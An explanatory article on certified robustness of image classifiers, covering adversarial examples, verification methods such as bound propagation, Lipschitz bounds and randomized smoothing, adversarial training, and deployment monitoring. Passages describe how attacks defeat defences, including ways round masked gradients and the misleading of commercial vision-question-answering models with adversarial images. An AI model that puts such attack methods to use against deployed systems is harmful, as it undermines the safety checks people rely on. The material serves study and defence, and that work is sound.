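# Limits of certified robustness for deployed machine-learning systems and the role of monitoring

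## What is a robustness certificate, and what is a deployed system?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers began to look for such proofs, mostly for models that label images, after they found that a tiny change to an image could change its label. A deployed system is a model in use, together with the sensors that feed it, the software around it and the people who act on its output. Anyone deciding whether to release such a system must judge how much of the evidence for its safety can come from certificates, and how much has to come from testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

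### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the usual notation, in which a neural network turns the input x into a score for each label and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the right label gets the highest score for most of the training images.

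An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could change a network's prediction with alterations too small to see, and the same altered images often misled networks trained on different data.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that a well-known image network gave to a photograph by moving each input number by 0.007. On that network's scale, this is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They attributed the result to small changes adding up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the weights have an average size of m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in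 whichever direction raises the sum, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a small colour picture with 3,072 numbers and an ε of 0.01, that is about 31 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so adversarial examples seldom turn up by chance, even though they take little computation to find deliberately.

### Distance between inputs

To measure how slight a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule that gives a single size to a list of changes. Two norms dominate this field. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

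If a grey picture has two pixels with brightness 0.70 and 0.60, darkening them to 0.67 and 0.56 changes them by 0.03 and 0.04. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the larger of the two changes, 0.04.

In larger images, the two norms can give very different distances for the same change, because an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel move by the full amount at once. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ limit for it is 2/255, or two brightness steps on a scale of 255. Changing every number by that amount produces an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43, so a stated distance means little without its norm. Neither norm matches human eyesight exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, but researchers use them because they are workable approximations. The norm and the limit together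 define the usual threat model, which is the set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make.

### What a certificate proves

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to the input x. The classifier is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Under this definition, any altered input x′ within distance ε of the original gets the same label. The definition is "local" because it concerns the surroundings of one input.

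A certificate is a proof of that statement for one classifier, one input, one norm and one distance. The distance up to which it holds is the certified radius. A toy case shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel picture "bright" whenever the two values add up to at least 1. The picture with values 0.70 and 0.60 adds up to 1.30, which leaves 0.30 to spare. If neither pixel moves by more than 0.15, the sum cannot fall below 1, so the label has to stay "bright". That argument is a complete certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, and it covers every picture in range without anyone having tried a single one. (In the ℓ2 norm the radius would be about 0.21.)

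Real networks have far too many weights for a one-line argument, so proving robustness requires a verifier, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines as a program that takes the classifier, the input and the distance, and either establishes robustness or returns "unknown". The paper also stresses that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may be hard to mislead even though nobody has a way to prove it. The proof shows only that the label stays the same throughout the radius, even if that label is wrong.

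### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack is a search for an altered input that changes the model's predicted label. One such input is enough to disprove local robustness, but a search can fail either because none exists or because the search was too weak to find one.

The history of defensive distillation shows how wide that gap can be. The method trains a second network on the softened output scores of a first one, and in early tests it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks and, against the same defence, found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

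Brau and colleagues describe this as the common pattern for defences without a proof. The main division in the survey *SoK* (2020) is also between empirical defences, which a new attack may overcome, and approaches that come with a certificate. The underlying weakness remains. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used basic attack techniques about a decade old to mislead commercial models that answer questions about images.

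### Certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy

Researchers would like to know a classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it labels both correctly and robustly at a chosen distance. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, because in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the network's size. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it.

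Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified. It is a lower limit, because a verifier may fail to prove robustness that is really there. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacks that the researchers tried. It is an upper limit, because those attacks may have missed something. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the relation as

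certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for networks trained to label CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255. Averaged over six training runs, the networks labelled 81.59% of unaltered test images correctly and 70.62% after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified 64.43%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 64.43% and 70.62%, and about 6% of the images remain undecided.

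The limits can also be nearly useless. De Palma measured a second network, which was trained on attacked images with nothing done to make later proof easier. It did better under attack, at 73.26%, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The verifier may have been unable to prove robustness that the network has, so such a low figure does not show that the network is fragile.

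The inequality holds only when both figures come from the same images, the same norm and the same distance. Chiron and colleagues report a network with 47.45% accuracy under attack and a higher certified accuracy of 55.89%. This is possible because the attacks could move an image by 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, while the certificates reached only to 36/255, or about 0.14. Each figure is standard in its own line of research, but together they do not give lower and upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy at any single distance.

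Certified accuracy is also measured on a test set. Each certificate is a proof about one test image and does not cover new images that arrive in use. Some methods can produce a new certificate with every prediction. Otherwise, the 64% figure is an estimate of how often new inputs would be certifiable, and it depends on those inputs resembling the test images.

### The system around the model

A robustness certificate applies to a function with fixed weights, but a deployed system includes more than that function. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the parts of such a system in its guidance on machine-learning applications. A piece of software or hardware contains the model. That piece and the conventional components that prepare its inputs and process its outputs form one constituent of a subsystem, which works alongside other subsystems that may contain no machine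 learning.

One of the agency's example cases is a visual landing guidance system. In a simple hypothetical version, a camera films the ground ahead, preprocessing software crops and rescales each picture, a network detects whether a runway is in view, and further software turns the answer into guidance for the pilot. Dirt on the lens or a different rescaling routine alters the network's input before any certificate applies. The software that runs the network rounds its results, whereas many proofs assume exact arithmetic. The pilot may trust the guidance too much, or ignore it. The system should also have a fallback, a safe action to take when something seems wrong, which here could be to withdraw the guidance and leave the landing to the pilot.

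Systems also change after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 described difficulty keeping up with rapid releases from their vendors. Each retrained model has new weights and needs new certificates, and it is unsettled how much the certified results may change. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. The spread in certified robustness between seeds was larger than almost all the improvements that 11 earlier papers had reported for their new methods. The six runs by De Palma agreed much more closely, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 percentage points around the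 mean. The spread evidently depends on the network and the training method, so a developer cannot assume that it will be small.

### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Engineers limit what they promise about a system by specifying its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed and tested it. For automated driving, the standard definition in CCAM Taxonomy's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In aviation, developers also use the operational design domain to guide how they select, collect and prepare data for the model, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). For the runway camera, it might specify daylight, a minimum visibility and paved runways, though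 any such list only approximates the real world.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. It can occur outside the operating conditions, as when snow covers a runway that the designers assumed would be clear. It can also occur within them. If an airline moves its flights from noon to late afternoon, every landing may still meet the operating conditions even though the pictures no longer resemble the test set.

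Certificates of the usual size give little protection against changes in lighting. They cover changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop in light that darkens a white pixel by a tenth changes it by 0.1, more than twelve times that limit.

### Four kinds of evidence

Proofs, tests and the two main forms of monitoring differ most in which inputs they cover. The table applies each to the runway camera.

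| Evidence | Inputs covered | A finding it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input in a small, stated set | No change of up to 2/255 per number alters the label of this picture |
| Test | A sample | The network labelled nearly all of the recorded approaches correctly |
| Runtime monitor | The present input | This picture is too dark to rely on, so guidance should stop |
| Drift monitoring | The recent stream of inputs, outputs or errors | This month's pictures are darker than those in the test set |

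A proof can cover a set of inputs too large to test one by one. For example, if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may change by at most 2/255, each can take up to five values. The number of permitted images can then have more than 2,100 digits, though all of them would look like the same photograph to a person.

A test can include dusk, rain and a worn runway surface, but unlike a certificate, it covers only the cases that somebody collected. Its result carries over to later cases only if they resemble that sample. Rao and colleagues add that most evaluations before release happen in controlled settings that lack much of the variety of real use, and that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input.

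A runtime monitor checks each input or output while the system runs and can trigger the fallback. It also checks cases that nobody foresaw, but its results can be wrong. Drift monitoring tracks statistics over time to detect whether a system has become worse. It can reveal a gradual change that no single input would show, but it needs a series of inputs to distinguish the change from ordinary variation, and by then the system has already acted on them.

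## How is a robustness certificate computed?

The two-pixel classifier needed only a one-line certificate because its score was a plain sum of the inputs. A neural network combines many such sums and applies nonlinear functions to the results, so its scores don't follow one simple formula. Researchers prove robustness for these networks in three main ways. Bound propagation calculates how far each value inside the network can move. Lipschitz methods limit how steeply the scores can change. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and certifies the result.

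### Interval and linear bounds

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Bound propagation works with the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin over every rival stays above zero for all permitted inputs, the label cannot change. Suppose a small network has one input x, two identical neurons

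h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1),

and a margin of h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The original input is 0, and an attacker may move it anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the two neurons always have the same value, the margin is 0.1 for every x and the label is safe. The difficulty is to get a program to establish this without trying every x.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one layer at a time. Here x + 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so do h₁ and h₂. The margin therefore lies between 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −0.9 and 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. Because this range includes negative numbers, it does not prove that the margin stays positive. A margin of −0.9 would require h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest, which cannot happen because both depend on the same x. The method includes this impossible case because it tracks the range of each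 neuron separately.

Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by carrying formulas in x instead of numbers. Since x + 1 is never negative in this range, both neurons equal x + 1 exactly. The margin is then (x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.1, where the x cancels out and leaves the true value of 0.1.

The formulas are exact only if no neuron's sum can change sign. When a sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the bend in the ReLU falls inside the range, and researchers call the neuron unstable. The verifier bounds the ReLU's graph over this range between two straight lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the graph's endpoints at l and u. The lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

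Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, used such lines in a method called CROWN. It starts from the output and works backwards. A neuron that raises the margin is replaced by its lower line, and a neuron that reduces the margin by its upper line, until only the input is left. The result is a linear lower limit on the margin, a·x + c, whose smallest value has a simple formula. If each of the n inputs may move by up to ε from its original value in x₀, the smallest value is

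a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The same idea works for smooth activation functions if suitable lines enclose them. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to compute a certificate for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

The straight-line bounds can be too loose to prove that a positive margin is positive. If both neurons in the example are ReLU(x) instead of ReLU(x + 1), their sums range from −0.5 to 0.5 and both are unstable. The upper line is 0.5x + 0.25 and the best lower line is 0.5x, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.25) + 0.1 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the true margin is still 0.1.

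Errors of this kind never put the calculated limit above the true margin, so a positive limit proves robustness, while a negative one leaves the question open. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) run a fast verifier first and use a slower one only on the inputs that remain undecided, since one sound proof is enough. For one network that reads handwritten digits, this took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower verifier alone.

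### Splitting into cases

A verifier can remove the remaining error by dividing the problem into cases. In the changed example, both neurons equal x when x is at least 0, and both equal 0 when x is negative. The margin is 0.1 in both cases, and the cases cover every permitted input, which proves that the label is safe.

Branch and bound automates this:

1. Calculate a lower limit on the margin.
2. If the limit is not positive, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where its sum is at least 0 and one where it is negative.
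3. Calculate a new limit for each case, and set aside any case whose limit is positive.
4. Repeat the split for the cases that are left.

The procedure is complete, meaning that with enough time it always gives a definite answer. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no bends remain within any case, so the margin is a linear function over a region with flat sides. Linear programming can find the exact minimum of such a function. If the minimum is positive in every case, the verifier has a certificate. If it is negative in some case, the input that produces it is an adversarial example.

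The calculation has to use the conditions that define each case. Suppose the verifier splits the two ReLU(x) neurons separately, which gives four cases. In one of them, the first neuron is on and the second is off, which is impossible because x would have to be both at least 0 and below 0. A method that ignores these conditions would still compute a margin of x + 0.1 for this case over the whole permitted range. That margin falls to −0.4 at the lower end of the range, so the method cannot rule out the case.

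*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built the conditions into linear bound propagation. In this case x is assumed to be at least 0, so subtracting βx from the margin, for any β of 0 or more, cannot increase it. A lower limit on the result is therefore also a lower limit on the margin. With β = 1, the x cancels and the limit becomes 0.1, which settles the case. The program searches for good values of β on graphics processors. It ran up to about a thousand times faster than earlier branch-and-bound verifiers that solved a linear program for each case. It can also stop early and report the lowest limit found so far, which is still sound.

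### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a complete verifier on networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The verifier usually needed to check only a tiny fraction of them, because splitting about a tenth of the neurons often determined the states of the rest. But the running time rose steeply with the size of the region. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

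The same paper argues that the general problem of deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A certificate establishes that the answer is "no". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

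To show that this is hard, Katz and colleagues translate a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a condition that a variable be false becomes 1 − x. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network calculates

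y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For each clause of a 3-SAT puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's conditions holds and 0 if none does. The output is the sum of these values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach that number would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

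The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. One was that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and the original construction did not rule all of these out. Their version adds a check for each input,

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The other gap concerned the quick check of a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed checking the offending input itself, but they gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of neurons that are on and off instead, since fixing that pattern leaves only a linear program to solve.

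Verification remains NP-complete even for networks with a single layer, so making a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, so some networks may still be easy to verify, and many verifiers depend on training that makes the network easier to analyse.

Bound propagation requires access to the model's weights, and the verifier must have valid bounds for the model's activation functions. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), it also usually requires substantial changes to training, and the time and memory it needs grow with the size of the model. But its certificates hold with certainty, at least in exact arithmetic.

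### Lipschitz bounds

Lipschitz methods do not follow individual neurons through each new input. They use a single number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. If F(x) is the list of scores for the input x, then

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

A certified radius follows from this in a few steps. Let M be the margin between the highest score and the second highest. If an attacker moves the input by an ℓ2 distance r, the whole list of scores moves by at most Lr. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the top score by some amount t and raise its rival by the same t, leaving all other scores alone. The list then moves by √(t² + t²) = √2·t, while the margin shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r. It stays positive as long as

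r < M/(√2·L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. If L were 10, the same margin would give a radius of 0.042.

A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

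### The Lipschitz constant of a deep network

Every network made of ordinary layers and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing its smallest valid value is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input, and for a ReLU it is 1.

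The product is often far too high because the direction one layer stretches most is often not the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return the original two numbers, so the true constant is 1. Using the product would reduce the radius in the earlier example from 0.42 to about 0.11.

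The error grows with depth. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the example of a network with 110 linear layers and a Lipschitz constant of about 235. The product of the layer constants is about 10¹⁰, more than 40 million times too high. A constant of only 1.23 per layer is enough to produce an estimate this large.

Orthogonal layers solve the problem by changing the network rather than the estimate. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. Multiplying an input by such a matrix can rotate or reflect it but does not change its length. Each layer therefore has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is 1 for any number of layers.

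Training would normally make the weight matrix W lose its orthogonality, because each update changes the weights freely. One solution is to train an unrestricted matrix θ instead and compute the weights as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. W is then orthogonal for every θ. With two inputs, W is a rotation, and training sets its angle. A penalty that only encourages orthogonal weights does not guarantee that they are orthogonal.

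A layer that isn't strictly orthogonal can still be useful here if it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs. A developer can make a layer 1-Lipschitz by dividing its weights by their largest stretching factor, but this may shrink other directions unnecessarily. ReLU also loses information about distance, because it maps every negative number to 0. Some 1-Lipschitz networks replace it with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and so leaves the length of the vector unchanged.

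Once the network is trained, a Lipschitz certificate takes almost no extra computation. The network calculates its scores once, as it would for any prediction, and the margin gives the radius. A deployed system could therefore compute a new certificate with each prediction. Like a certificate from bound propagation, a Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability, provided that L is an upper limit.

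The main drawback is that this method restricts the network's design. Standard attention layers, which are central to language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Training must also produce wide margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins will give correct certificates with tiny radii. Cullen and colleagues note that the certified radii are often smaller than those from randomized smoothing.

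### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about the network's design. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an input x, g adds random noise to x many times and chooses the label that f gives most often. The noise added to each number in x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In principle, g uses the exact probability of each label over all possible noise.

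Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far g's label is guaranteed to hold. If f gives the most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same label for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

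The proof uses the base classifier that would be hardest to protect. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and moving x moves the whole cloud. Suppose f gives label A to 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that A loses support fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction of movement, separates it from the other label. That boundary must lie 1.28σ from the cloud's centre for 90% of the cloud to be on A's side, so the centre has to move 1.28σ before A loses its majority. With any other base classifier that gives A the same 90%, A keeps its majority for at least that distance. The radius is exact for this worst case, so no method could certify a larger one from the two probabilities alone.

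Brau and colleagues point out that averaging over noise gives a Lipschitz bound: if p is g's probability for any one label, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The same radius formula follows from this bound, which is the kind an orthogonal layer obtains from its weights.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so a program has to estimate it by sampling. The procedure used by Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

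1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count, calculate a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh copies matter because reusing the first votes would overestimate the probability of a label that had won by luck.

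The resulting certificate is probabilistic. For any one input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g can change its label, so the expected number of such errors over 10,000 inputs is at most ten. This chance comes only from the random noise the program draws, and is not the share of permitted changes with which an attacker succeeds.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Even a classifier that gave every input the same label, and so had an infinite true radius, could not receive a larger certificate. The maximum radius grows slowly with more samples. At the same failure probability of 0.001, a radius of 4σ would need about 218,000 unanimous samples, and 5σ would need about 24 million. Reducing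 the failure probability to one in a million lowers the maximum radius for 100,000 samples only slightly, to about 3.6σ.

A developer can raise the limit by choosing a larger σ, but stronger noise hides more of the picture. The base classifier has to recognise the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise. Delattre and Cao describe a newer alternative that places a separate noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as one base classifier.

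### Abstention and running cost

Cohen and colleagues use a simpler procedure, with fewer samples, to label an input without calculating a radius. It compares how often the two most common labels occur among the samples and abstains if the difference could easily be due to chance. At their usual setting, the chance that it returns a label different from g's is at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

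An attacker can make abstention more common with a change just inside the true robust radius, which may leave the correct label with barely more than half of the votes. The exact classifier g would still return that label, but a program that samples only some of the votes will often abstain. The certificate therefore protects against a switch to another label but does not guarantee that the program will answer, so a system that uses smoothing needs a fallback for when it abstains.

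Computing a certificate takes much longer than predicting a label. In the ImageNet experiments, a prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Many processors can share the work because the noisy copies are independent, but a certificate at these settings still requires about 100,000 runs of the base classifier, whereas a Lipschitz certificate requires one run of a specially built network. A camera system that has to respond several times a second could more easily label each picture by a vote over a few noisy copies, but it would have no certified radius around that picture.

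## Do regularisers and adversarial training guarantee anything?

An orthogonal layer has a guaranteed Lipschitz constant because its construction rules out weights that would violate it. Many other methods only encourage robustness. A developer can add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises an unwanted property, or train the network on attacked images. These methods often make a network harder to mislead, but they rarely prove anything about a particular input.

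### Penalties and constraints

Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training data. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the network's scores to probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability. If the loss on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), the right label has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct.

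A regulariser changes the objective to loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training can still end with a large penalty if the loss falls by more than the penalty term rises. A constraint limits the search to weights that satisfy the property, so the property holds however training turns out.

Even a fixed limit on a network's Lipschitz constant L has to be tight enough to give useful certificates. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks under different limits. Every network had valid certificates, but certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 was 62.12% for L = 4 and 0.77% for L = 128. They gave no certified figure for networks trained without such a limit, including one that still labelled 61.88% of images correctly after AutoAttack.

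### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay, the most common regulariser, adds

λ(‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_K‖_F²),

where W₁ to W_K are the weight matrices of the layers and ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. No matrix can stretch an input by more than its Frobenius norm. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms is therefore an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, though often a very loose one. A matrix that leaves 100 numbers unchanged has a stretching factor of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10. For ten such layers, the limit would be 10¹⁰ instead of 1.

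Parseval regularisation, which Brau and colleagues trace to work by Cisse and colleagues, aims directly at orthogonal weights. For each layer it adds

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. If training did nothing but reduce this penalty, with a suitable step size, each stretching factor s would change to s(3 − s²)/2 at every step. A factor of 0.9 would become 0.986 and then 0.9997. But training also has to reduce the classification loss, which keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and only a few correction steps are affordable after each update.

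Small errors in orthogonality build up with depth. If ‖WᵀW − I‖_F is 0.1 for a layer at the end of training, that layer can stretch an input by up to √1.1, or about 1.05. Fifty such layers can together stretch it by up to about 11, which reduces the certified radius to about one-eleventh of what exact orthogonality would give for the same margin.

Both penalties act on the weights, which are the same for every input, so a developer can calculate a valid Lipschitz bound from the trained weights. The guarantee comes from that calculation, and nobody knows before training how strong it will be.

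### Penalties on the slope at training inputs

Other penalties act on how steeply the network's output changes around each training input. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓℓ, lists how fast the loss ℓ changes with each number in the input x. An input-gradient penalty adds

λ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If an attacker can move every input number by ε, the loss rises by about ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, so the penalty estimates the harm that a very small ℓ∞ attack could do. A Jacobian penalty adds λ‖J(x)‖_F², where J(x) is the table of rates at which every score changes with every input number. Its Frobenius norm limits how steeply the whole list of scores can change at x.

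Neither penalty limits the slope a short distance away. Suppose that each input is a single number and that the training set contains only 0, with label A, and 1, with label B. A small network calculates the score

s(x) = −1 + 100·ReLU(x − 0.04) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.06)

and returns B when the score is positive. The score is −1 up to x = 0.04, climbs steeply to 1 at x = 0.06 and then stays there. It is flat at both training points, so the gradient and Jacobian penalties are exactly zero. Yet the label changes at 0.05, so the robust radius at the input 0 is only 0.05.

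The straight line s(x) = 2x − 1 gives the same scores as the stepped network at 0 and 1, so it has the same loss. Its robust radius is 0.5 at both points, ten times the stepped network's radius at 0. But both penalties are higher for the line because its slope at the training points is 2.

A guarantee requires the steepest slope anywhere, the Lipschitz constant. In the stepped network this is 100, and the score at 0 must change by 1 to switch sign. The guaranteed radius is therefore 1/100 = 0.01, which is valid but well below the true radius of 0.05.

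Networks trained on real images can do much better than this example suggests. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied an input-gradient penalty to a large ImageNet network. The network labelled 51.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The same architecture scored 0% with ordinary training and 56.12% with adversarial training, which took about 1.6 times as long per batch as training with the gradient penalty.

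The success depended on smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried the penalty on a smaller network with ReLUs, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and robustness barely improved. When they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth activation, the network did almost as well as with adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the damage directly. It aims to choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

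max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f_θ is the network with weights θ and y is the right label. This is a min-max problem: the inner step finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

The usual inner step is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the permitted range.
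2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input number by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has left the permitted range to its edge, and repeat from step 2.

After a few rounds, the training program updates the weights using the altered image. In experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, training with three rounds took almost four times as long as ordinary training.

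The search may stop short of the true maximum, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and making that bound small does not limit the worst case. In the stepped network with ε = 0.1, a search that starts at 0 finds a gradient of zero and never moves, even though the input 0.06 would receive the wrong label. A random start would land on the slope or beyond it 30% of the time here, but that does not guarantee that the search will find the error.

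Adversarial training also leaves networks hard to certify, as De Palma's 1.2% result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 showed. At 8/255, a network trained the same way labelled 41.62% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the first 500. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where a network trained for a limit of 1/255 had 34.17% accuracy under attack and 17.4% certified accuracy.

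### Gradient masking

Many early defences looked strong because attacks that follow the gradient failed against them, much as they did on the stepped network. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the causes suggested ways round them:

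- Some defences processed the image with a step that has no useful gradient. The attack ran that step as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.
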